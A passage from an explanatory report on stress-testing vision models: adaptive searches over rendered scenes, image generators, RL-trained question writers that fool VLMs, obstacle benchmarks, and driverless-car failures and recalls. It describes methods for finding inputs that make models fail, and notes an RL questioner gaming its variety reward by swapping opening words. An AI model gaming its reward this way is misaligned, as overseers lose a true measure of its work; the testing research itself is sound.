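| 3 | Straight above, light 5 | 0.475 | 0.70 |
| 4 | Straight above, light 4 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 5 | Straight above, light 3 | 0.70 | 0.97 |
| 6 | Straight above, light 2 | 0.735 | 0.80 |

The system passes the first test, so the search moves to the corners, which are farthest away. The third test finds a failure, and the search then continues from there along the top row.

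The search never finds the worst setting, half below with light 4, where the loss is 0.99. That setting scores only 0.40 because the nearest tested setting, two steps away, had a low loss. This kind of search works when nearby settings have similar losses, and it tends to miss an isolated failure in a region where the tested settings had low losses.

With only 25 settings, the search has little advantage over random testing, since five random tests would find a loss of 0.9 or more about half the time. The search helps more in larger spaces, where random tests rarely land near a failure.

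### What 500 steps did to two classifiers

Shu and colleagues tested two classifiers, AlexNet and the more accurate ResNet34, on ShapeNet, a collection of 51,190 computer models of objects in 55 classes. Twelve factors determined each scene. The researchers fixed three of them, the angles of the sun, at random values. The examiner searched the other nine, which controlled the sun's brightness, the brightness and position of a lamp, and the position and tilt of the camera. The reinforcement-learning version chose from 100 values for each, so it had 10¹⁸ combinations to search.

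From each class, they took the object that the model had recognised most confidently. The table gives the mean probability the model assigned to the right class.

| Model | Examiner | Start | 100 steps | 300 steps | 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | Reinforcement learning | 64.0% | 65.9% | 18.9% | 2.3% |
| AlexNet | Bayesian optimisation | 60.1% | 43.6% | 30.0% | 25.4% |
| ResNet34 | Reinforcement learning | 69.0% | 68.6% | 38.9% | 13.1% |
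| ResNet34 | Bayesian optimisation | 64.2% | 54.9% | 48.1% | 45.6% |

Both classifiers had trained on images with random values of all twelve factors, so the examiner was not simply testing them under conditions outside their training. Some settings made them fail even on the objects they recognized best.

Bayesian optimisation was ahead after 100 steps, and reinforcement learning was ahead after 300. But the two methods may not have used the same number of images per step. The reinforcement-learning examiner used batches of 32. If each step drew a full batch, its 500 steps took 16,000 images per object, while Bayesian optimisation needed about 500. In that case, Bayesian optimisation would have been well ahead for the same number of images.

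The published procedure also differs from the formula by averaging the loss at the last step instead of the highest loss found. In the search by hand, it would report 0.80 after six tests, although the fifth had found 0.97. This explains how AlexNet's score could rise from 64.0% to 65.9% in the first 100 steps. If the procedure had kept the worst result for each object, the score could not have risen. The figures for Bayesian optimisation are probably affected more, because it keeps trying unexplored settings until the end.

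Some of the failures may also be unfair. Barrels and bowls were among the easiest objects to find failures for, because both look like plain round shapes from below. A person might not be able to tell them apart from that angle either. Failures were harder to find for aeroplanes, which have distinctive features from every side.

To check that the examiner could find a known weakness, Shu and colleagues trained ResNet34 only on images taken from within 30 degrees of level, then let the examiner search all camera heights. With a can as the object, ResNet34's failures formed two large groups, as expected, one with the can seen from above and one with it seen from below.

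The same method can search for the settings under which a vision model does best. *MAPS* (2026) uses this to check 3D models before they are used in tests. For each of 2,618 objects, it searches nine scene parameters for an image that a standard classifier recognises. The search succeeded with at least one of the three classifiers tried for all but five objects. If no setting makes an object recognisable, the 3D model may be at fault, and a tester should check it before blaming the classifier.

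### Failures that a search misses

The highest loss a search finds is only a lower bound on the true worst loss, because a longer search or a different method may find something worse. Nugent and Deng provide a good measure of how much a search can miss.

They wrote programs that draw scenes for four tasks: working out which way each part of a surface faces, finding the pixels that belong to a chair in a simple room, doing the same in a fuller room, and locating a person's joints. Most tools of this kind, including 3DB, can vary the lighting and the placement of objects. Their programs also vary the objects' shapes, and the scenes of the fuller room have 69 parameters.

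Two search methods equally split a budget of two million images for each trained network. One divides the parameter space into smaller and smaller boxes. The other is CMA-ES, which *MAPS* also uses. It draws a cloud of random settings, finds those with the highest loss, then moves and reshapes the cloud around them. The table compares the searches with an ordinary random test, for networks trained on random scenes.

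| Task | Scene parameters | Largest error in 65,536 random scenes | Largest error found by searching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surface direction | 25 | 5.5° | 43.4° |
| Chair, simple room | 13 | 0.004 | 4.77 |
| Chair, full room | 69 | 0.016 | 2.50 |
| Human joints | 49 | 114 mm | 569 mm |

The chair errors are average losses per pixel. A network that gave every pixel a 50% chance of being part of a chair would score 0.69, so a loss of 4.77 means the tested network was confidently wrong about much of the image. The random test did not reveal this. By the zero-failure formula, a kind of failure that is absent from 65,536 random scenes probably occurs in fewer than about one in 22,000 such scenes.

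To check whether the searches had missed anything, Nugent and Deng tested every network on the worst scenes found for all the others. This raised the worst error on surface direction by at most 5%. In the full chair scenes, however, the worst error of the networks trained to resist such searches rose to 2.65 times what their own searches had found. Even with two million images per network, those searches had missed scenes that a search against a similar network found.

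Compared with training on random scenes, training with a search running alongside cut the worst error found by a factor of about three on average, but slightly raised the error on typical scenes. In the joint-finding task, the worst error fell by 25 cm while the median error rose by 1.1 cm. This is better than Alcorn and colleagues got from retraining, but the test scenes came from the same graphics programs as the training scenes, so the result does not show that the networks would work on new kinds of objects.

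Recent general-purpose models also failed. SAM 3, which marks any object that a user names, made errors in both chair tasks that were, at worst, more than 270 times its median error. A search of 100,000 images found a scene in which SAM 3D Body misplaced a person's joints by more than a metre. None of these models had trained on images rendered this way, so some of the errors may come from the style of the images. The worst scenes in the simple room were also hard for a person to make out, but those in the full room and in the joint-finding task looked easier.

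### Comparing models that took different tests

An adaptive search gives every model its own test, which makes the scores hard to compare. In the ShapeNet experiment, ResNet34 scored higher than AlexNet when both were tested with the same search method, whether reinforcement learning or Bayesian optimisation. Comparing scores across methods makes AlexNet look stronger, because it scored 25.4% after 500 steps of Bayesian optimisation, while ResNet34 scored 13.1% after 500 steps of reinforcement learning.

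A fair comparison therefore needs the same search method, the same allowed ranges and the same number of images for each model. It also needs several repeats, since these methods rely partly on chance.

Even then, one model may look better only because its failures are harder to find. Suppose a search against model A finds a worst loss of 0.6 and a search against model B finds 0.8. The tester then runs A on B's worst scene and gets a loss of 0.9. A is not safer than B, because the search against A missed a scene on which it does even worse.

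Exchanging the worst scenes, as Nugent and Deng did, takes only a few extra images per model. The comparison is fair as long as the tester has searched equally hard against every model. A model added later needs its own search first, or it will have an advantage, much as a new classifier does on photographs filtered with an older one.

Networks can also rank differently after the exchange than on a random test. In the simple chair scenes, the networks trained on random scenes had a lower maximum error on the random test than those trained with a search (0.004 against 0.030), but a much higher one after the exchange (4.77 against 0.72).

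Two models with the same worst loss can still differ in ways that matter to a buyer. One might fail on objects viewed from directly above, and the other only in very bright light. For a warehouse camera that points straight down in ordinary lighting, the model that fails in bright light is the better choice.

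## Using image generators and language models to find failures

A graphics program can draw only the objects, and vary only the settings, built into it. An image generator draws a picture to match a written description, called a prompt, so a tester can ask for a crayfish in a net without a 3D model of either. This makes the search open-ended, but the tester can no longer be certain of the right answer, because a generator given the prompt "bus" may draw a lorry.

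Words are also harder to search than numbers. A search can raise a camera slightly and compare the results, but it can't move from "in a net" to "on a flower" in small steps, so it needs another way to choose the next prompt.

### Generating, captioning and generating again

Wiles, Albuquerque and Gowal (2022), in *Discovering Bugs in Vision Models using Off-the-shelf Image Generation and Captioning*, took their suggestions from the classifier's own mistakes:

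1. Generate many images of one class, with a prompt such as "a realistic photograph of a fly (insect)", and measure how often the classifier gets them wrong.
2. Have a captioning model describe the images it got wrong.
3. Generate new images from each caption and measure the failure rate again.
4. If the rate has risen, try the caption's sentences one at a time to find the part that matters.

They ran this on ResNet-50 for three classes and ignored mix-ups between closely related classes. For each class, they picked one wrong answer to track.

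| Prompt | Any counted error | Particular wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Persian cat | 0.11% | Snow leopard, 0.00022% |
| Persian cat, green background | 0.64% | Snow leopard, 0.0032% |
| Fly | 0.48% | Bee, 0.0014% |
| Fly on a flower | 4.11% | Bee, 0.72% |
| Crayfish | 0.93% | Chain-link fence, 0.00047% |
| Crayfish in a net | 6.31% | Chain-link fence, 1.73% |

A flower in the picture made the classifier about 500 times as likely to call a fly a bee. Nobody could have measured such a rare confusion without an image generator. The first row alone took 9.1 million generated images of cats, 20 of which the classifier labeled as snow leopards.

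These failure rates are useful for comparing one prompt with another, but not for estimating how often the classifier fails on real photographs. On ImageNet's own test images, the same classifier got 16% of Persian cats, 8% of flies and 18% of crayfish wrong. Wiles and colleagues suggest that the rates differ because the generator draws unusually typical examples.

A second problem is that the labels can be wrong. In a separate check, the generator drew the wrong object for 1.45% of unambiguous prompts, which is more than any of the three starting error rates in the table. Some of the counted errors may therefore be correct answers for images that show the wrong object. Longer prompts can make this worse. When the researchers asked for a saltshaker with a slice of lemon on its side, one image showed the lemon but no saltshaker.

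To check the results, the researchers repeated the test with DALL·E 2, another generator. The classifier mistook none of 30 flies for bees without the flower and nine of 30 with it. Chance is unlikely to explain that difference, but a generator might draw something like a bee when the prompt mentions a flower. Real photographs would resolve this, but the researchers used only 30 for each search phrase. Flies mistaken for bees rose from zero to two with the flower, and crayfish mistaken for fences rose from zero to four with the net. If the flower and the net made no difference, both bee errors would still fall in the flower group about a quarter of the time, and all four fence errors would fall in the net group about 6% of the time.

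### Choosing prompts and photographs

A caption can only describe a mistake that has already happened. Metzen, Hutmacher and colleagues (2023), in *Identification of Systematic Errors of Image Classifiers on Rare Subgroups*, searched the prompts directly for kinds of image that were rare in the training data. They kept the number of prompts manageable with combinatorial testing, a software engineering method that covers every combination of values for a few attributes at a time instead of for all of them together. Four attributes with ten values each make 10,000 possible prompts, but 100 well-chosen prompts can include every pair of values from different attributes.

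The method identified systematic errors with high accuracy in a controlled test, then found new ones in ImageNet classifiers. Testing only pairs of conditions could still miss a failure that requires three, like the monkey with a guitar in the jungle.

*Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models* (2022) introduced AdaVision, a tool in which a person and a language model choose topics. The tool then retrieves photographs that match both the topic and the failures found so far. Across 100 retrievals on each of 12 topics, it found significantly more failures than a search that did not adapt, because a few failures quickly led to others like them. Using retrieved photographs also avoids the risk that an image generator will draw the wrong object, but a person still has to judge the vision system's answers.

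The models in these three studies are now several generations old. Their methods carried over to VLMs.

### Objects that are not there

*DASH* searches for objects that a VLM wrongly reports. For each of 380 objects, a language model first writes 50 descriptions of scenes that might fool the VLM. The simpler version of DASH then searches billions of web images for photographs that match these descriptions.

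In the other version, an image generator draws each description, and the program adjusts the numbers that the generator computes from the text. This gives the search the small steps that words lack. It tries to minimise:

−log P(VLM answers "yes") − log(1 − P(detector finds the object))

The first term falls as the VLM's confidence that the picture contains an object, such as a dam, increases. The second rises if a dam does appear, which stops the search from lowering the first term by drawing one. The program then uses the generated pictures only as search queries, so every failure it reports is on an existing web image.

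It retrieves 20 photographs per query and keeps those for which the VLM answers "yes" and the detector finds nothing. For each one it keeps, it retrieves 50 similar photographs to see whether the VLM repeats the mistake, which separates failure modes from isolated errors. Across three VLMs, both versions together found about 19,000 groups containing about 950,000 images.

The version with generated pictures found more failures, and stranger ones. For one VLM and the word "dam", the descriptions led to four groups of failures, mostly waterfalls and other water. The generated pictures led to ten, including cartoon frogs, a park bench and bare feet, which a language model would be unlikely to suggest.

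People checked 3,800 of the images found for one VLM, PaliGemma. The object it reported was present in 5.2% of them and 7.8% were unclear, leaving 87% as definite errors. That share was much lower for POPE, an established benchmark for the same kind of mistake. Of the 137 PaliGemma answers that POPE counted as errors, people found the object present in 25.5% and could not decide on another 22.6%.

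Many of the failures depended on the wording of the question, which a search through photographs with one fixed question cannot reveal. When the researchers tried 11 other wordings, PaliGemma still answered "yes" 71.6% of the time on average, but only 31% of the time to a wording close to one used in its training.

### Searching for questions

*Discovering Failure Modes in Vision–Language Models using RL* (Jain, Yang and colleagues, 2026) and *FuzzingRL* (Xu, Mao and colleagues, 2026) train one vision–language model to write questions that another gets wrong. *VLTEST* (Duan, Lin and Yang, 2026) alters the image and the text together.

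| Method | What the search changes | What decides the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Wiles and colleagues | Generated images | The prompt |
| Metzen and colleagues | Generated images | The prompt |
| *Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models* | Choice of real photographs | A person |
| *DASH* | Choice of web images | An object detector |
| Jain and colleagues | Questions about fixed photographs | A VLM |
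| Xu and colleagues | Questions, with light changes to photographs | A VLM, or a person in doubtful cases |
| Duan and colleagues | Both image and text | The original answer, if a VLM agrees that it still holds |

Jain and colleagues use three models. A questioner writes two questions about each of 1,000 photographs from COCO, the collection of everyday scenes. The model under test answers them, and a third model checks both the question and the answer. Only the questioner learns. In slightly simplified notation, its reward for a question is:

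R = a · (D₁ + D₂) · V · (1 − C) − b · (1 − V)

V is 1 if the question is valid and 0 if it isn't. A valid question is grammatical, asks only one thing, can't be answered without the image and has one clear answer. C is 1 if the tested model answers correctly. The questioner therefore gets a reward of a only for a valid question that the tested model answers incorrectly, and a penalty of b for an invalid question.

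D₁ and D₂ reward variety. D₁ is 1 minus the similarity in meaning to the closest question about the same photograph that the model has already got wrong. D₂ is 1/(1 + n), where n is the number of stored questions, across all photographs, that begin with the same two words. Suppose a new question has a similarity of 0.7 and begins with "How many", as do nine stored questions. Then D₁ + D₂ is 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4. A question with a similarity of 0.2 and an opening that no stored question shares scores 0.8 + 1 = 1.8.

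The table shows the results when the questioner and the tested model both started as Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small open model.

| Questioner | Valid questions | Wrong answers to valid questions | Kinds of skill tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 83.73% | 32.20% | 109 |
| Trained on questions from existing benchmarks | 83.86% | 37.02% | 99 |
| Retrained five times on its own successes | 88.37% | 38.36% | 103 |
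| ConMe, an earlier prompting method | 76.63% | 39.89% | 107 |
| Reinforcement learning | 83.44% | 47.58% | 126 |
| Benchmark questions, then reinforcement learning | 86.70% | 50.73% | 109 |

The paper's method had a failure rate of 47.58%, about 19% higher than ConMe's 39.89%. The paper's conclusion claims 16% more failures than the best baseline, but the figures behind that claim, 126 and 109, come from the last column. That column counts the kinds of skill the questions required, such as reading signs or comparing parts, whether or not the model failed at them. The most effective questioner, in the last row, tested no more kinds of skill than the untrained one.

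### How far to trust the rates

Another VLM, Gemini 3 Flash, produced the percentages in that table. It was not used in the training, so the questioner could not learn to exploit its mistakes. People agreed with it on 80% of 2,000 judgements about whether a question was valid and 75% of 1,200 judgements about whether an answer was wrong.

The 80% agreement on whether questions were valid is only modestly above chance. People and Gemini would agree 72% of the time if each independently called about 83% of questions valid. For wrong answers, chance agreement is about 50%, so 75% is about halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

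What this does to the failure rates depends on which way the judge errs. If it misjudges 25% of right answers and 25% of wrong ones, a true failure rate h produces a reported rate of:

r = 0.75h + 0.25(1 − h), so h = 2r − 0.5

The trained questioner's reported 47.58% then becomes about 45%, ConMe's 39.89% becomes 30%, and the untrained questioner's 32.20% becomes 14%, so the advantage of training is larger than reported. But if the judge raised false alarms about eight percentage points more often on the trained questioner's questions than on ConMe's, the trained questioner's lead over ConMe would disappear.

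Training made the questions harder to judge. One asks for the traffic light immediately to the left of a train and south-west of a stop sign, and some people would also get it wrong. Jain and colleagues report that their human study confirmed the gains. Reinforcement learning probably did find more failures, but the tested model's true error rate could easily be noticeably higher or lower than 47.58%.

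### What variety costs

A search rewarded for every failure may keep returning to the first weakness it finds. Jain and colleagues measured this effect by removing the two terms that encourage variety.

| Reward | Valid questions | Wrong answers to valid questions | Kinds of skill tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| No variety terms | 89.67% | 66.70% | 108 |
| Variety in meaning | 87.18% | 56.54% | 118 |
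| Variety in meaning and in opening words | 83.44% | 47.58% | 126 |

Without the variety terms, the questioner kept reusing a few templates such as "How many", and the tested model answered 66.70% of its valid questions incorrectly. With both terms, the error rate fell to 47.58% and the questions covered 18 more kinds of skill. The tested model was the same throughout, so neither rate measures how reliable it is.

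Using a stronger model to write the questions also raises the error rate. Qwen3-VL-8B got 29.37% of the valid questions wrong when a model with 3 billion parameters wrote them, and 38.97% when a model with 7 billion did.

The questioner can also score well on the variety term in its reward without asking more varied questions. When the term was based only on the first word of a question, the questioner swapped "What" for "How" and otherwise kept its templates. Using the first two words worked better than using one or four.

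Training with four questions per photograph instead of two raised the skill count from 126 to 137 and lowered the failure rate to 42.79%. However, a skill counted only if more than 20 questions called for it, so asking more questions raises the count even if the questions are no more varied.

### Questions that work on other models

Xu and colleagues borrow fuzzing from software testing, where it means feeding a program many altered inputs to see which ones break it. Their questioner works through 24 abilities, such as counting and reading text, and eight ways of making a question harder, such as adding a negation or a misleading hint. Some tests also flip the photograph or add mild noise. A flip changes the correct answer to a question about left and right, but not to one about the number of cars.

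The questioner writes several questions that test the same ability on the same photograph. Each question scores 1 if the tested model answers wrongly, 0 if it answers correctly and −1 if the photograph doesn't contain the answer. Training then makes the questioner more likely to write questions like the highest-scoring one and less likely to write questions like the lowest-scoring one.

GPT-4o judges each answer five times. If at least four verdicts agree and GPT-4o reports high confidence in them, that verdict is used. Otherwise, a person decides. This is sensible because people agreed with GPT-4o in 88.12% of the confident cases but only 61.14% of the rest.

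After four rounds of training, the accuracy of the tested model, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, had fallen from 86.58% to 65.53%. The researchers stopped there because further training made the questions harder for that model but often no harder, or even easier, for others. The model often answered "yes" when the answer was "no", miscounted groups of more than five objects, and made mistakes on hypothetical additions such as "if 20 identical cars were added".

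The comparison with other questioners seems to contain a mistake. The paper reports that its trained questioner fooled GPT-4o 34.47% of the time, while untrained questioners reached at most 7.59%. But 34.47% is exactly the final error rate of Qwen2.5-VL-32B, and elsewhere the paper gives GPT-4o an accuracy of 83.86%, or an error rate of 16.14%. If 16.14% is correct, training added little, because a larger untrained model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, fooled GPT-4o 14.67% of the time by following examples of the eight techniques.

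### Failures that need both a new image and new words

A VLM may cope with a slightly altered photograph, and with a reworded question, but fail when it gets both. To show that the combination is responsible, a tester has to rule out each change on its own. Duan and colleagues do this with four tests:

| | Original text | Reworded text |
|---|---|---|
| **Original image** | Model must be right | Model must be right |
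| **Altered image** | Model must be right | Model must be wrong |

To alter an image, their program turns it into a grid of 32 × 32 codes, replaces the most common codes with others, and converts the grid back into a picture. Converting an image to codes and back blurs some details even if no code changes, so the "original" image in the tests has also been converted this way. Language models reword the text. In one example, the program changed only the shading of some donuts and the phrasing of the question "What color are the donuts?" The VLM's answer was brown in the first three tests and yellow in the fourth.

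A VLM judge then decides whether the original answer is still correct, without seeing the tested model's answer. After that, it decides whether the model was wrong. The judge confirmed 81.7% of 148,314 apparent failures in six models. In most of the rest, the alteration had changed the correct answer. Graduate students checked samples of the confirmed failures and agreed with 88.8% to 94.6% of them, depending on the task and type of failure.

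The judge rejected 22.5% of the failures in which both the image and the text had been changed. It rejected nearly all of these because of the combined input itself, and the single-change tests removed only another 2.8%. Those tests are still needed because the program runs them first to find changes that the model handles separately, then combines those changes. When it combined unfiltered changes at random, about a quarter of the pairs included at least one change that had already altered the model's answer.

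Even a confirmed failure need not mean that image and text interact. Each change may weaken the right answer a little, until the two together tip the balance. Duan and colleagues measure the model's margin, the log-probability of the right answer minus that of the wrong one. If the two effects simply add up, then:

margin with both = margin with new image + margin with new text − original margin

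Suppose the original margin is 3, and it falls to 1 with the new image alone and to 1.5 with the new text alone. The formula predicts a margin of 1 + 1.5 − 3 = −0.5 with both, so the model should fail even if the two changes don't interact. If the single changes leave margins of 2 and 2.5, the formula predicts 1.5, and a joint failure would involve a true interaction. Only 16.5% of the confirmed joint failures that the researchers could classify involved a true interaction.

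The method found 91 to 197 confirmed joint failures per 1,000 combined tests for an older group of task-specific models, and 112 to 250 for four general-purpose models, including GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. These are counts of failing inputs, many of which may share a cause. All the failures came from deliberately altering images that the model had first handled correctly.

### What the generators leave out

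Wiles and colleagues' search found that a green background made a classifier more likely to mistake a Persian cat for a snow leopard, but it missed the effect of snow, which was five times worse and raised the overall error rate to 8.15%. The generator rarely put a cat in snow unless the prompt specified it, so no caption mentioned snow. Generators also produce some rare things too often. By one estimate, only one crayfish in 10,000 is blue, but 9% of the generated ones were.

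Some situations are hard to generate even when the prompt specifies them. *AMVICC* (Basappa, Goel and colleagues, 2026) tested three image generators on prompts for specific details and had people grade the pictures. The best generator, Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, got 75% of the prompts about quantities right and 79% of those about text. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large got 50% and 43%. The study is small, and the percentages imply only 24 prompts about quantities and 14 about text.

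VLMs struggled with counting too. If a tester asks for five pedestrians and the generator draws four, a detector that finds four will look as if it has missed one. A VLM that checks the picture may also miscount and fail to catch the error. A graphics program, or a person with a camera, is therefore still the safer choice for some tests, including those that depend on the number of people. The same concern applies to driving world models, which generate video of traffic.

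Searching for questions avoids badly drawn images but limits the tester to the photographs it already has. In the study by Jain and colleagues, the questioner trained with reinforcement learning tested 11 kinds of skill that no other questioner did, but missed six that at least one other covered. More training would not have led it to ask about a baby in the road if none of its 1,000 photographs showed one.

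## Unusual obstacles and situations on the road

Models that label street scenes usually learn a fixed list of classes. The benchmark for Cityscapes, a widely used collection of street photographs, uses 19 classes to evaluate models, including road, car and person. None of them is for mattresses, so a model that has to give every pixel one of the 19 labels may label a mattress as "road". The car needs to detect that something is in the way, even if it can't identify the object.

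Researchers have built several test sets for obstacles like this. Driverless taxis are now in service, and some have missed a hazard, while others have detected one and driven on.

### Test sets of things a model cannot name

Pinggera, Ramos and colleagues (2016) collected pictures of lost cargo for *Lost and Found* by placing objects on the road and driving towards them with a pair of cameras. They used 37 kinds of object, such as crates, tyres and car bumpers, and labelled about 2,100 images. They measured how much of the obstacles a program found and how much clear road it wrongly marked as obstacles. Their own program compared the two camera images to find surfaces that stood up from the road, without trying to identify them. It could detect an object 5 cm high from 20 metres away, a distance that a car at 50 kilometres per hour covers in about 1.4 seconds.

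Blum, Sarlin and colleagues (2019) reused some of these images in *The Fishyscapes Benchmark*. They left out scenes where the obstacle was a child or a bicycle, because ordinary training sets include both. They also pasted objects from other photographs into Cityscapes scenes. The organisers run developers' submitted programs on hidden images.

The real obstacles have been harder to detect than the pasted ones. In *Residual Pattern Learning*, Liu, Ding and colleagues (2023) reported an average precision of about 96% on the pasted objects but only about 54% on the real ones. Real lost cargo is often small and far away, and a pasted object may have edges that make it easier to detect. A tester who used only the pasted objects would greatly overestimate how well the method detects real ones.

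*SegmentMeIfYouCan* (Chan, Lis and colleagues, 2021) has two sets of real photographs. The first contains 100 pictures from the internet that show something unusual anywhere in the scene, such as an animal or an odd vehicle. For the second, the researchers photographed objects on the road ahead, including at night and in snow. The simplest method they tried, which flags pixels that an ordinary model classifies with low confidence, had an average precision of 28% on the internet pictures and 16% on the road obstacles.

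Two years later, Nayal, Yavuz and colleagues (2023) reported about 94% and 95% in *RbA*. These scores are calculated over pixels, so one large cow counts more than ten small boxes. On *SegmentMeIfYouCan*'s other score, which counts whole objects and penalises false detections, RbA reached only about 52% on the internet pictures and 57% on the road obstacles. Newer methods have probably done better. The object score is more useful for driving because a car can crash into a small box too.

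*CODA* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2022) collects unusual objects from three existing sets of driving data. The researchers used lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses, to pick out objects that a trained model didn't recognise, and people then checked and labelled them. The resulting dataset has 1,500 scenes with about four unusual objects each. Ordinary detectors trained on large driving datasets had an average recall of at most 12.8% on these objects. Recall is the share of the objects that a detector finds, averaged here over stricter and looser rules for how well a box must fit.

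Researchers later used CODA scenes to test vision-language models. *CODA-LM* (2024) concluded that even commercial models such as GPT-4V did not handle these scenes well. GPT-4V is now several generations old, and GPT-6 Astra's score of 80.8 on general driving questions suggests that newer models would do better. But a good written description of an obstacle is weak evidence that a car could detect it in time to brake.

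### Why testers count missed objects and false alarms together

An obstacle detector scores how likely each pixel is to belong to an obstacle, and the tester again has to choose a threshold. A low threshold finds nearly every obstacle but also flags shadows and manhole covers. If the detector flagged every pixel, it would miss no obstacles, but the car could never drive.

Even a low false alarm rate can produce more wrong detections than correct ones, because obstacles take up so little of the image. Suppose an image has two million pixels and a box on the road covers 2,000 of them. If a detector flags 95% of the box's pixels and 1% of all the others, it flags 1,900 pixels correctly and about 20,000 wrongly. Only about 9% of the flagged pixels belong to the box.

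Fishyscapes and *SegmentMeIfYouCan* both report the two figures in this example. The 1% is the false positive rate at 95% recall, and the 9% is the precision. Average precision combines the precision at every threshold. CODA's recall counts only missed objects, so a detector could raise its recall by drawing more boxes.

A false alarm can cause a crash if the car brakes hard and the driver behind does not react in time. At 30 images a second, one false alarm in every 1,000 images means one about every 33 seconds. Developers can make the car brake only after the system detects an obstacle in several images in a row. This removes many false alarms, but it also delays braking when the obstacle is real.

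### Rare situations from Waymo's own driving

A car can detect every object and still choose a dangerous path. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a dataset from Waymo, tests the choice of path. Its 4,021 driving segments, about 12 hours in all, show situations that make up less than 0.03% of everyday driving, such as roadworks, debris on the road and emergency vehicles. These situations are rarer than those in most test sets, but a frequency of 0.03% is still about 300 times one in a million.

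The model receives images from eight cameras, the route, and the car's recent movement, and predicts where the car should go over the next five seconds. For each segment, people rated three possible paths from 0 to 10. A predicted path that stays close to one of these gets that path's rating. The score falls as the prediction moves further away, but never below 4. This is fairer than comparing the prediction only with what the driver did, because there is often more than one safe way past an obstacle.

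*Poutine* (Rowe, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2025) describes the model that won Waymo's 2025 challenge with a score of 7.99 on the test segments. An earlier version scored 8.12 on a separate set of segments, where the car's actual path scored 8.13.

These results don't show that the model drives as well as the original driver. The recording continues the same way whatever path the model predicts, so the model never has to recover from its own mistakes. The score is also an average, and even the worst path scores well above zero, so a model that scored 8 on 99 segments and predicted a path into a worker on one more would still average 7.96.

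### How Waymo generates an elephant or a flood

In February 2026, Waymo presented the Waymo World Model, which generates unusual encounters for tests, such as meeting an elephant. Waymo's cars have probably never met one in many millions of miles of driving. A world model is a generator that continues a scene step by step and responds to what the car does.

Waymo started with Genie 3, a general world model from Google DeepMind trained on a very large collection of videos. Videos contain no lidar data, so Waymo trained the model further to generate lidar points as well as camera images. Waymo's cars use both sensors, so an elephant that appeared only in the camera image would not be a realistic test.

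Engineers can control a scene in three ways. They can describe changes in words, such as different weather or the addition of an elephant. They can change the layout, including the traffic lights and the positions of other road users. They can also take a recorded drive and send the car along a different path, and the model generates what the sensors would have recorded there. The published examples include a tornado, a car-sized tumbleweed, and a flooded suburban street with furniture floating in it. The model can also turn ordinary dashcam footage into a scene with both camera and lidar data.

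Waymo's announcement shows that the scenes look convincing but gives no figures for how well these tests predict what its cars do on real roads. Waymo could check this by generating copies of recorded drives and comparing how its software behaves in each copy and in the original. The rarest scenes, such as an elephant on the road, are the hardest to validate because Waymo may have no real lidar recordings of them.

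Waymo wrote that the simulations prepare its software for rare situations long before its cars encounter them in the real world. About two months later, one of its cars drove into floodwater. Waymo hasn't said whether it had tested the software on that kind of road or how the software performed, so the incident doesn't prove that the simulated floods were unrealistic.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

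On the evening of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with an employee behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates major transport accidents in the United States, published a detailed timeline of the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

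| Seconds before impact | How the system classified Herzberg | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other object | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | None |
| 3.9 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and other object | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | None |
| 1.5 | Other object | Planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle, in the car's path | Began a one-second wait |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Sounded a warning and began to slow down |

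The car was travelling at about 44 miles per hour when it first detected Herzberg, roughly 110 metres ahead. On a dry road, it could have stopped within about 30 metres by braking hard. The system would have received a perfect score on a test that measured only whether it detected an obstacle.

The system never classified the woman walking across the road as a pedestrian, because Uber had not designed it to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Each time its classification of her changed, the system stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path, so it repeatedly treated her as a new object with no history of movement.

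Uber had added the one-second wait because it worried about false alarms. During that second, the car did not brake hard while the system checked the danger and the employee had a chance to act, but she was looking at her phone. Uber had also switched off Volvo's built-in emergency braking. The NTSB gave the employee's failure to watch the road as the probable cause and criticised Uber's inadequate safety procedures.

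### What the cars detected before recent recalls

Waymo and Zoox, Amazon's driverless taxi company, have since recalled their cars over several kinds of rare situations. In the United States, companies file recalls with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator. A recalled taxi usually stays in service and gets new software or new limits on where it may drive.

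| Recall | Vehicles | Did the car detect the hazard? | What the car did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, school buses (December 2025) | 3,067 | Yes | Slowed or stopped, then drove on too early |
| Waymo, flooded roads (May 2026) | 3,791 | Yes | Slowed down but did not stop |
| Waymo, freeway work zones (June 2026) | 3,871 | Not always | Drove into closed lanes at speed |
| Zoox, heavy smoke (July 2026) | 105 | Not reliably | Entered a fire scene, then braked hard |

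**School buses.** American drivers must stop for a school bus while its red lights are flashing, because children may be crossing. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the company's software also tries to keep out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. An August 2025 release changed how the software predicted other road users' behavior. After that, a car correctly waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus, and drove on.

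The rule about blocking buses had not caused this problem before the update, so tests of the older version could not have revealed it. Waymo found the cause in October, when its cars were passing stopped buses more often, and installed a fix in November. The company knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

The fix may not have been enough. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA opened an inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles on November 9, 2026, because most of the violations had happened after the fix. The school district in Austin, Texas, had recorded 19 violations, including one in which a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing. Waymo said it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026.

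**Flooded roads.** On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded section of road with a 40 mph speed limit. The car detected water that might be too deep to cross and slowed down but kept driving, according to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). KEDT's *Waymo and Tesla brought driverless cars to San Antonio in 2026* (2026) reports that floodwater in San Antonio washed a car off the road.

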